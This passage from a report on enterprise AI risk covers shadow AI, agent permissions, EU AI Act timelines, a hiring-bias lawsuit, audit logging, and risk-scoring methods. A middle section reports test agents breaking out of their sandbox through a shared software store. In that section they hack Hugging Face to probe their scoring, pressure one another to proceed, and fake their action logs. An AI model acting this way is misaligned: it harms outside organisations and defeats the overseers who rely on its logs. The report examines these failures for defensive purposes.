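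Offering an approved alternative is probably the better first step against shadow AI, since most employees who use it just want to finish their work. In the example, the salespeople summarise contracts in personal chatbot accounts, and the company could give them a business account whose terms it has checked. The supplier would still receive the contracts, but the company could control how long the supplier keeps them and who can see them.

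Staff received training at 30% of the organisations IBM studied. Verizon's contributors have long found that a small group of employees commits a large share of policy violations, so spending an hour with those employees may help more than an annual course for everyone.

Verizon suggests countering deliberate abuse by reviewing the recent activity of anyone with access to sensitive data who resigns or loses their job. It says this simple check has caught numerous breaches but gives no number. The check suits the most common pattern, in which employees take data when they move to a new employer or start a competing business.

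Any large company could measure some of these effects itself by introducing the approved tool in a randomly chosen half of its departments and comparing flagged uploads per employee with the other half for three months. This would be cheap and more informative than another survey of breached companies.

### Agents that hold staff permissions

An agent that works through an employee's account can misuse that access without any outside attacker. Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to complete an expense claim, but the receipt is missing. The assistant could report the problem, but it could also search a shared mailbox it has no reason to open, or invent a receipt. If it uses the employee's login, the company's records will attribute these actions to the employee.

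IBM calls the accounts of programs and agents non-human identities. They often have extensive permissions that are hard to track, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Only 46% of the organisations studied secure these identities in their AI workflows, and Baker Donelson reports that 36% of those organisations monitor how the identities behave, which is about one in six of all the organisations studied.

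### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The most serious known case of agents exceeding their access began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. In each task of the test, called ExploitGym, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they could all install software from the same internal store. Agents found ways to use this store to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

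METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices, where they analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to its models.

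About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without exploiting the programs, but believed the scoring software would detect the trick. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help the other agents.

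OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents searching for solutions online, but it agrees that they kept going because they were worried about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test never ran the check they feared, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents four days later.

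### Would the tiers have caught it?

A company that followed PurpleSec's scheme would have had trouble classifying this risk. The event was an outside attack that exposed data for Hugging Face, but it was closer to insider misuse for OpenAI, because the agents started from access that OpenAI had given them. PurpleSec's glossary limits insider misuse to deliberate abuse, however, and a security team watching for resentful employees would not have been monitoring its own test programs.

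No outsider had planted instructions either, so a filter on incoming text would have found nothing hostile at the start. Agents later influenced one another. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Under a broad definition, that message was a prompt injection. The usual defences guard against text from outside, but this message came from an agent of the same company.

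The top tier's controls would have been more useful than its labels. Blocking outgoing connections is a standard measure against data exfiltration and could have contained the agents, but only if the block had also covered the software store. OpenAI had cut off the agents' direct access but left the store connected so that the store could download packages.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Axios reports that the staff on call traced the activity to agents using a message board and decided that the test didn't need to stop. Another team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier. Better logging alone would not have been enough, because the people who received the alert did not recognise how serious the situation was. They would not have had to make that judgement if a rule had required tests to stop whenever an agent left its permitted area.

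Logs can also become unreliable if an agent can alter them. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes they noticed were small experiments, but they might have missed more convincing ones.

Few companies will face anything like this soon. The main model was an unreleased research system that OpenAI describes as highly capable, and OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards on tasks that called for hacking. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. METR's investigation did not cover safeguards, so OpenAI is the only source for this claim. One of OpenAI's commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it in a summary that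 has the same title as the full investigation.

The agent in the incident had a task it could not complete, no easy way to give up, and a connection that nobody thought of as a way out. These conditions are more common than the incident itself, and an email assistant can easily meet all three. The company can reduce the risk by giving the assistant its own account with only the permissions its tasks need, keeping its logs where it can't change them, and letting it report failure without trying again. The first measure is the usual remedy for excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list but is missing from PurpleSec's tiers.

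### Above or below prompt injection?

IBM's study of 602 organisations allows a rough comparison between prompt injection and shadow AI. Attacks on AI models or applications affected 21% of the organisations. The most common causes were compromised connections or plug-ins and badly configured cloud systems, at 27% each, so prompt injection cannot have caused more than 27% of these attacks. It therefore affected at most 6% of all the organisations, or about 34, compared with about 259 that had an incident involving shadow AI.

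Prompt injection breaches cost more on average, at $5.89 million compared with $5.39 million for shadow AI, but the prompt injection average may come from very few cases. The extra cost compared with other breaches works out to about $300,000 per organisation in the study for shadow AI (43% of $700,000) and roughly $50,000 at most for prompt injection.

The real gap is probably smaller than this sixfold difference, because companies often fail to notice successful injections and a breach can involve shadow AI without being caused by it. But the order would reverse only if prompt injection were several times more common than IBM's respondents realised.

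Careless disclosure and shadow AI therefore rank above prompt injection for a typical company, mainly because they are already happening there. Deliberate abuse is harder to rank because it is rare in Verizon's data but costly in IBM's. Both it and prompt injection are also easy to miss, so the evidence supports only a rough judgment that the two rank equally. PurpleSec's narrow definition of insider misuse excludes careless disclosure and shadow AI, the two types with the strongest case for the top tier.

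The company with the email assistant is less typical because any stranger can send its assistant instructions. The company has good reason to restrict the assistant's outgoing mail first, which takes an afternoon, and then give the salespeople an approved tool for their contracts.

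## Which risks depend on governance, and can they wait?

The risks in PurpleSec's middle tier (regulatory non-compliance, algorithmic bias and lack of auditability) often raise the question of who has the final say. If the sales director wants the email assistant to answer customers quickly and the security team wants to block its outgoing mail, the engineer who maintains it needs to know whose decision counts.

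### What a governance structure consists of

A governance structure for an AI system has five parts: a named owner, decision rights (who may change the system or switch it off), rules for approving new uses, records, and regular review.

Many companies have less of this than they think. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects oversight to include a named reviewer, that person's authority, the event that triggers intervention, the route for escalating problems, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It does not count an organisation chart as an oversight control. For the email assistant, one sentence could cover most of these requirements: "If the assistant sends a confidential file to an outsider, the head of IT switches it off without asking anyone, and tells the managing director the same day."

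Two documents describe such structures in more detail. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) gives voluntary guidance under four functions: govern, map (understand what a system is for and whom it affects), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for an AI management system, the policies and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. An outside auditor can certify a company against the ISO standard, but there is no certification for NIST's framework.

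| Part | Email assistant | NIST's framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The head of IT answers for it | Documented roles, with executives responsible for decisions about AI risk | Top management assigns responsibilities and authority |
| Decision rights | The owner can switch it off | Someone decides whether a system should go ahead, and someone has the job of deactivating it if it misbehaves | Designated managers approve the plan for treating risks and accept what remains |
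| Rules for approval | No new data source without the owner's consent | The organisation sets how much risk it will tolerate | Written criteria separate acceptable from unacceptable risks |
| Records | A list of what it can read and do, and logs of what it did | An inventory of AI systems and documented test results | Risk and impact assessments, and a statement of which controls apply and why |
| Review | Every quarter | Planned monitoring and periodic review | Internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals |

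A company with one assistant could write most of this down on two pages. Certification takes far more work, because the company must show an auditor that it follows its own routines.

Both documents are about process. As PurpleSec notes, NIST's framework covers governance, bias and risk processes but doesn't name specific attack methods. An ISO certificate confirms that a company has a way of finding and treating risks, but it doesn't show that the company's assistant resists hostile email. A company could meet the standard while accepting an unwise risk, as long as the responsible manager approved it.

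### Regulatory non-compliance: the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI, not the technology itself. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk, from banned practices down to uses with few or no rules. The Act gives different duties to providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use one at work, as the company with the email assistant does.

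The strictest rules cover high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, and they were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them with six days to spare. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. The timetable is now as follows, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* and the summary in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026):

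| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work; a duty to support staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, with two more years for models already on the market |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system; labelling deepfakes; fines for developers of general-purpose models |
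| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks on the output of older generative systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

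An assistant that summarises and drafts email is not high-risk, so in December 2026 the company has few duties under the Act. The company must take steps to support its staff's AI literacy, but since July it no longer has to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. If the assistant answers customers by itself, they must be told that they are dealing with an AI system.

This changes if the personnel department starts using the assistant to compare job applicants. From December 2027, the European Commission's *Article 26* would require the company to follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform both its workers and the people the decisions affect. Software can add an AI label to every outgoing message, but it can't reliably detect that a department is using an old tool for a new purpose.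 A rule requiring approval for new uses could catch this if the personnel department knows about the rule.

The penalty article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, caps fines for banned practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For most other breaches, including a deployer's, the cap is €15 million or 3%. The higher figure applies in both cases, except that the 2026 amendment gives companies just above the EU's "small and medium-sized" category the lower one for breaches other than banned practices. Such a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million for a deployer's breach. These caps don't show how often regulators will impose the maximum fines.

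The amendment also leaves a large gap. If a private company's high-risk system is already in use before the rules start, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. A company that installs a CV-sorting tool in mid-2027 and never changes it might never have to comply, though suppliers rarely leave AI products unchanged for long.

### The Commission's plans for Anthropic and OpenAI

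The Commission may soon examine how the Act applies to models that escape from a test. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December, or possibly January, over the incidents in which their agents hacked other organisations. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Publicly, a Commission spokesperson has said only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

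The Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. The companies could argue that it exempts research and development before a product goes on sale. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. No court has ruled on either argument. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for a breach.

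The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, and the Commission asked its first questions in October. Within three months, an event that belonged in PurpleSec's top tier had become a compliance problem. OpenAI's answers will depend on what it wrote down before and during the test.

### Algorithmic bias: *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has disabilities, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023, after employers that used its software rejected him about a hundred times. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that some rejections came within hours of his applying.

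The case concerns three features. One compares the skills in a CV with those in a job posting, one rates how well an application fits the job, and one searches past applicants for people to suggest to recruiters.

Mobley and the other plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, a theory under which a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in 2024 but let the disparate impact claims continue. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains why a software supplier can be a defendant. The court found it plausible that employers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which would make Workday their "agent".

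In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone the tools had screened. According to the motion, as described by lawyers at Duane Morris in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the gap in rejections was more than 18 standard deviations from the expected result for Black applicants and more than 15 for women.

These numbers measure how unlikely it is that a gap arose by chance, not how big the gap is. Suppose a tool puts forward 10% of men and 9% of women. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the gap is 0.8 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. With 560,000 of each, the same gap is 18 standard deviations, which rules out chance. But women still advance at 90% of the men's rate, which passes the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that US regulators use to spot a possible problem. A bias test should therefore report both the number of standard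 deviations and the ratio of the two rates. Neither figure shows that the tool caused the gap, because the groups may have applied for different jobs or the employers may have treated them differently.

Workday denies the claims. It told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that its customers control their own hiring, its technology looks only at job qualifications, and it tests its products for harm to protected groups.

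On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse the class action, which could cover millions of applicants. It also asked her to dissolve a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim since she provisionally allowed it in May 2025. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports Workday's argument that, for most of these people, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored or ranked them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and the expert gave no opinion on what caused the gaps. The judge has not decided either request and will hold a hearing on 9 March 2027.

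Workday also says that applicants reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weak because most applicants get rejection or silence everywhere. It would be better to compare the rejection rates of similar applicants at the two groups of employers.

### What bias testing can settle

A bias test is a useful technical measure because it can reveal a gap between groups that nobody would notice from individual decisions. Before buying a hiring tool, the company could test it by running past applications through it and comparing the results by group.

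Removing race and age from the data is a poor safeguard, because a model can still treat groups differently by using other information linked to those traits. One claim in the Workday case is that the software filters out people with gaps in their employment history, which would count against those who had been ill. A company that doesn't hold data on a trait will struggle to detect the different treatment.

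Collecting such data raises its own legal problem because EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. The 2026 amendment lets providers and deployers use sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if they can't do so with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. They must also restrict access to it, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. An engineer can't decide alone whether a test meets these conditions.

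The test also can't determine what to do about its result. If a tool puts women forward at 85% of the rate for men, the company could drop the tool, remove the criterion responsible, or keep the criterion because the job requires it. Someone with authority over hiring has to choose and write down the reason. The lawyers at Duane Morris expect future cases to examine how companies tested and monitored their tools as well as what the tools produced.

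### Lack of auditability: reconstructing what an assistant did

The argument over who was scored shows how an unfairness claim can turn on records. Security investigations depend on them just as much. Suppose the company learns in June that a competitor has the Project A files, and suspects the email assistant. It would need the following records:

| Record | What it lets an investigator establish |
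|---|---|
| The user's request, the account and the time | Whether an employee asked for the files to go out |
| The full context window, with the source of each passage | Whether a stranger's email contained a planted instruction |
| The model's version and the developer's instructions at the time | Which system was running, and whether a recent change matters |
| Every tool call, with its details and result | Which files the assistant opened and where it sent them |
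| Any approval, and what the approver saw | Whether a person had a real chance to stop it |
| The mail server's own log | Whether the message left, whatever the assistant recorded |

The fourth record is the minimum, because without it the company can't even show that the assistant was responsible. The second distinguishes prompt injection from an ordinary mistake. It is also the bulkiest, but the company can save space by storing a reference to each email, as long as nobody deletes the originals. The last record guards against false logs like those some of OpenAI's agents produced.

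These records show what happened but not why the model did it. The Commission says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. Investigators can partly find out by rerunning the saved context through the same model. If the assistant tries to send the files in 30 of 100 runs with the stranger's email included, and in none of 100 without it, the email almost certainly caused the theft. This only works if the supplier still offers that version of the model.

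Standard logs may also miss the human causes of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough for high-risk work shared by people and AI, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. This applies especially to approval records, since an "approved" entry is almost no evidence of oversight if the approver saw a one-line summary and clicked within a second.

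From December 2027, high-risk systems in areas such as hiring must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the purposes of these records, including spotting risky situations and monitoring how the system operates. For most systems, the article doesn't specify which fields to record, so a company has to work out what its investigators would need.

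Deployers of high-risk systems must by law keep logs for at least six months, but that may be too short for security. If a theft happens in November and the company learns of it in June, six-month logs no longer cover it. Keeping everything for years, however, gives intruders another store of confidential text to find, as happened at McKinsey. One compromise is to keep tool calls for two years and full contexts for six months. The company also has to decide who may read the logs, as the appliedAI Institute advises, and practise retrieving them. IAPP finds that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems in question.

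Logging software therefore does more for auditability than any single tool does for compliance or bias. But it can't stop an attack, and it helps little if nobody reads the alerts.

### How good is the evidence that governance reduces incidents?

The evidence that governance works is fairly weak. IBM's figures link poorly supervised AI to costlier breaches but can't show whether governance prevents those breaches. Verizon's check on departing employees has a better record, but it is one narrow procedure and it finds harm after it has happened.

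OpenAI's summer test is the most suggestive case, because with a firm stopping rule it would probably have ended at the June alert. But this is only one case, and a missing rule is always easy to identify in hindsight.

Certification could eventually provide better evidence of whether governance reduces incidents. Insurers could compare companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026 with similar companies certified in 2028, counting the incidents in each group between those dates. Companies that never apply would be a less fair comparison because they probably take less care in general. Insurers should compare incidents of equal severity and count only those that outsiders discovered, because better logging helps a company find more of its own problems, which can make good governance look harmful.

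Until somebody does this, the case for governance rests mainly on reasoning about what a company can't do without it. That reasoning is strong for having an owner and keeping logs, but much weaker for having a long policy manual.

### Can the middle tier wait?

Legal deadlines give companies less reason to act now than they seem to. The EU's bans and transparency duties already apply, but its rules for high-risk uses are a year away and have been postponed once. A company that had rushed to meet the original date of August 2026 would have spent its money 16 months early. Older laws already apply to AI, however. Mobley sued under discrimination law three years before the EU's high-risk rules were originally due. A company that already uses AI to sort job applicants should therefore test it for bias now, while one that uses AI only to summarise email can leave bias testing until later.

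Logging is more urgent than policy because nobody can do it retrospectively. If the company switches it on in May, it will never learn what the assistant did in March, whereas the disorder caused by a late policy ends once the policy is in place. The company also needs logs to find out how often attackers try prompt injection, and so whether that risk belongs at the top of its own list. Basic logging should therefore start with the first group of controls, and before some of them.

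Assigning owners can't wait either. No one inside the company owns the salespeople's personal chatbot accounts, so no one can set their permissions or check how long the supplier keeps the contracts. The official assistant also needs an owner who can settle the argument over its outgoing mail. Assigning one takes only naming a person and stating their authority in a sentence. The security team can block the assistant's outgoing mail this afternoon and leave the full set of policies for next year.

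PurpleSec's tiers are its answer to which risks an organisation should prioritise first, and the word "immediate" in the top tier's name suggests that they are an order of work. They can also be read as types of response, which has some support in PurpleSec's wording because it wants governance in place before incidents happen. But a busy security manager will read the list from the top and may never reach the middle. Treating the tiers as types of response works only if each tier has its own start date, and logging and ownership should start at the same time as the immediate controls.

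## How is a risk scored by likelihood and business impact?

A general ranking can't tell a particular company what to do first. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (2017), written for its older web application list, warns that the ratings ignore both how likely anyone is to attack and what an attack would do to the reader's business. PurpleSec also leaves companies to score risks with whatever method they already use. The choice of method matters because common methods can put the same four risks in different orders.

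### Expected annual loss

The most direct method multiplies two numbers:

expected annual loss = events per year × average cost per event

A frequency of 0.05 means one event every 20 years, and a frequency of 6 means one every two months. If a theft happens once in 20 years and costs €800,000, the expected loss is €40,000 a year. This is a long-run average, not a forecast of the loss in any particular year.

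Because the result is in money, a company can compare it with the price of a safeguard. In an example from OWASP, controls that cost $100,000 and prevent $2,000 of fraud a year would take 50 years to pay for themselves.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers start from a similar calculation, multiplying severity, probability and the amount of AI use. The insurer would then adjust the price for the system's design, the customer's industry and the chance that one failure hits many customers at once.

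Suppose the company with the email assistant has 400 employees and also uses a tool that screens job applications. Every input in this table is an invented assumption:

| Risk | What counts as one event | Events per year | Cost per event | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff disclosure | An employee exposes confidential data, and the company has to deal with the consequences | 6 | €12,000 | €72,000 |
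| Biased screening tool | Rejected applicants win or settle a discrimination claim | 0.03 | €1,500,000 | €45,000 |
| Prompt injection with data theft | A stranger's email makes the assistant send out confidential files | 0.05 | €800,000 | €40,000 |
| Compliance failure | A regulator penalises the company for something else, such as not telling customers that they are dealing with AI | 0.2 | €150,000 | €30,000 |

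The definitions prevent double counting. If a theft leads to a fine, the fine is part of the cost of the theft and not a separate compliance failure.

### The same four risks in a matrix

A risk matrix replaces both numbers with ordered categories. Someone chooses a level for likelihood and a level for impact, and the cell where they meet gives the rating. Many organisations number the levels and multiply them. The company might use these five:

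| Level | Events per year | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.01 | Less than €1,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.1 | €1,000 to €10,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 1 | €10,000 to €100,000 |
| 4 | 1 to 10 | €100,000 to €1 million |
| 5 | More than 10 | More than €1 million |

The order changes:

| Risk | Likelihood × impact | Matrix score | Rank in the matrix | Rank by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff disclosure | 4 × 3 | 12 | Joint 1st | 1st |
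| Compliance failure | 3 × 4 | 12 | Joint 1st | 4th |
| Biased screening tool | 2 × 5 | 10 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Prompt injection with data theft | 2 × 4 | 8 | 4th | 3rd |

Compliance failure has the smallest expected loss but ties for the highest rank in the matrix. This happens because its frequency and cost are both near the bottom of their bands, and the matrix scores them the same as values near the top. For example, a €150,000 penalty and an €800,000 theft get the same impact level.

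Multiplying the levels distorts the scores further. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that such levels only put things in order, like finishing positions in a race, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. In this matrix, level 4 stands for values a hundred times as large as level 2 but counts only double. Adding the levels suits tenfold steps better, but it still misranks the risks. Three tie on 7, and prompt injection remains last on 6, below a compliance failure with a smaller expected loss.

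### Cox's critique

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that risk matrices can rate a smaller risk above a larger one and give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Cox added that the categories are open to interpretation, so two people may give the same risk opposite ratings.

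Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from a US military safety standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, which comes to 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week. Another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency level, but the matrix treats a one-ounce spill as negligible damage. The first leak therefore rates as medium and the second as high, even though the first loses more than five times as much fuel.

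Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can do worse than chance when more severe hazards are rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the argument with a four-cell matrix. As a numerical check, suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 is high, and the two always add up to 0.75. An event with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 gets a medium rating because one of its values is high. Its risk is 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.065. An event with 0.375 for both gets a low rating, but its risk is 0.14, more than twice as large. In this setup, every event rated low is a bigger risk than every event rated medium, so a manager choosing between the two would do better by tossing a coin, which would be right half the time.

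The company's risks follow this pattern to some extent, since staff disclosures are frequent and cheap while discrimination claims are rare and expensive.

Vatanpour and colleagues also tested for the problem in Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can pass on. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, as Cox's argument requires, yet the matrix put the larger real risks in the higher category. They found a reversal only after adding four artificial cases from a curve they had fitted to the data. The matrix did have poor resolution on the real data, because its "low" category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. This is only one set of hazards, but it suggests that Cox's worst case is uncommon and that poor resolution is the common problem.

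### What defenders of the matrix say

Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, grants that risk matrices can mislead but values them for quick results in workshops. Talbot says they keep participants on track and start a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot also objects that critics study poorly defined matrices in isolation, and compares this to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't reflect how people take the drug.

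Asking "What would it cost us if a competitor got the Project A files?" starts a discussion just as well as a risk matrix does, and the answer is easier to challenge than a colour. The company could fill in a matrix in an hour, and it would correctly show that staff disclosure matters, but vague levels can hide a disagreement. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Risk Scoring*, a scale written for AI agents, includes "material financial loss" in the level just below critical. One manager may take that to mean €20,000 and another €2 million, and both will agree to the rating. According to ISACA's *Case Study*, the security team at the telecoms company Swisscom also found it unclear what a rating such as "red" or "high" meant.

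Vatanpour and colleagues don't want to abandon matrices, but say the results should only inform decisions. For example, the company could use a matrix to set aside obviously trivial risks, then estimate frequencies and costs for the few that remain.

### OWASP's sixteen factors

OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology tries to make the levels less arbitrary by building them from smaller questions. An assessor scores eight factors for likelihood, four for technical impact and four for business impact, each from 0 to 9, and averages each group. An average below 3 is low, 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. The company might score prompt injection against its email assistant like this:

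| Group | Assumed scores | Average | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Attackers' skill 5, motive 4, opportunity 9, number of possible attackers 9; ease of discovery 7, ease of exploit 3, public awareness 9, lack of detection 8 | 6.75 | High |
| Technical impact | Confidentiality 7, integrity 1, availability 1, difficulty of tracing the attacker 9 | 4.5 | Medium |
| Business impact | Finances 7, reputation 4, non-compliance 5, privacy 5 | 5.25 | Medium |

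High likelihood and medium impact give an overall rating of high. If the technical and business impact levels differ, OWASP tells assessors with good business information to use the business level. In its worked example, this changes the overall rating from high to low.

Prompt injection gets a high likelihood under OWASP's factors but only level 2 of 5 in the matrix. The ratings differ because OWASP's factors measure how easy and attractive an attack is, while the matrix uses an assumed frequency of theft. An easy attack can still be rare, so an OWASP average can't replace a yearly frequency.

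Averaging also hides factors that should be decisive. If an attack required full access to the building, the opportunity score would fall from 9 to 0, but the average would fall only from 6.75 to 5.6. So the stand-alone archive computer from the first example could get a medium likelihood score even though no outsider can reach it.

The cut-offs can also reverse the order of two threats. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) applied the method to 52 threats to LLM systems, leaving out business impact because it varies between companies. An attack that stops an assistant from doing its job scored about 5.8 for both likelihood and impact, just under the threshold for high, and was rated medium. Theft of user data scored 6.5 for likelihood and 3.8 for impact, and was rated high. Multiplying the likelihood and impact averages instead puts the first threat ahead, at 33.1 to 24.4. Someone who cares most about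 confidential data may prefer the published order, but it results only from where the cut-off falls.

OWASP says people have debated for years how its method weights attackers' skill, and it refers readers to more mature alternatives such as NIST's guide.

### From single numbers to ranges

The expected-loss table has its own weakness, because nobody knows that a theft would cost exactly €800,000. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) uses ranges instead. Wang, Neil and Fenton describe FAIR as one of the most popular models for quantifying cybersecurity risk. Its standard is *Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1*, published by The Open Group, an industry consortium.

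An analyst first describes one specific loss, including who causes it, what they affect and who bears the cost. The analyst then estimates a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value for the loss's frequency and for its cost. Each range should contain the true value 90% of the time. To test a range, The Open Group suggests imagining a choice between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the true value is in the range, and the other pays $1,000 if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it.

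A Monte Carlo simulation then generates thousands of possible years. For each year, it randomly draws how many events occur and how much each one costs, then adds up the costs. The results show the average yearly total and how often each total occurs.

For the company, suppose the earlier costs were middle values, as likely to be too low as too high. A stolen mailbox might contain little of interest or the whole client list, so the company is 90% sure only that a theft would cost between a tenth of the middle value and ten times as much. For the other risks it is 90% sure of being within a factor of three. The frequencies stay the same. The next table uses a Poisson distribution for the number of events and a log-normal distribution, which allows for rare, very large values, for the costs. In a model this simple, formulas give the results that a long simulation would approach:

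| Risk | 90% range for one event | Average cost per event | Expected annual loss | Chance of losing over €1 million in a year | Chance of losing over €5 million in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection with data theft | €80,000 to €8 million | €2.1 million | €107,000 | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Staff disclosure | €4,000 to €36,000 | €15,000 | €90,000 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Biased screening tool | €500,000 to €4.5 million | €1.9 million | €56,000 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
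| Compliance failure | €50,000 to €450,000 | €187,000 | €37,000 | Under 0.1% | Almost zero |

Prompt injection moves from third place to first, although its frequency and median cost haven't changed. The median theft costs €800,000, but some thefts can cost far more and none can cost less than zero, so the average is well above the median. More than half of the expected loss comes from thefts that cost over €5 million, which would happen about once every 210 years. The company could go decades without one and wrongly conclude that its estimate was too high.

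The €107,000 for theft and the €90,000 for staff disclosure are effectively equal, because the inputs are rough and, as the Open Group warns, results can't be more precise than the inputs. The risks differ more clearly in the last two columns, which show that staff disclosures are a predictable expense while a theft could bankrupt the company. Analysts can convey this difference by reporting the chance of exceeding a given loss. The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) allows this, as well as reporting the average or the full distribution, depending on what the decision-maker needs.

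The ranges used in FAIR are still guesses, and they can look more scientific than they are if the company reports the result without its assumptions, which the standard requires analysts to document. But unlike a matrix, the calculation shows which guess affects the result most.

### Where the likelihoods come from

Incident records, the obvious source for attack frequencies, miss attacks that nobody notices. FAIR has the same gap because it counts a loss only once the company has observed it. Some databases also overcount by listing researchers' demonstrations as crimes. The large surveys don't provide frequencies either, because IBM studies only organisations that had a breach, and Verizon counts breaches but not the companies that had none.

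Records are more useful for estimating costs, although Trout and colleagues note that public AI databases rarely contain exact amounts. They suggest using figures from similar incidents that didn't involve AI, which is sensible because a leaked client list does much the same damage however it got out. They also warn that loss records go out of date quickly when the technology changes this fast.

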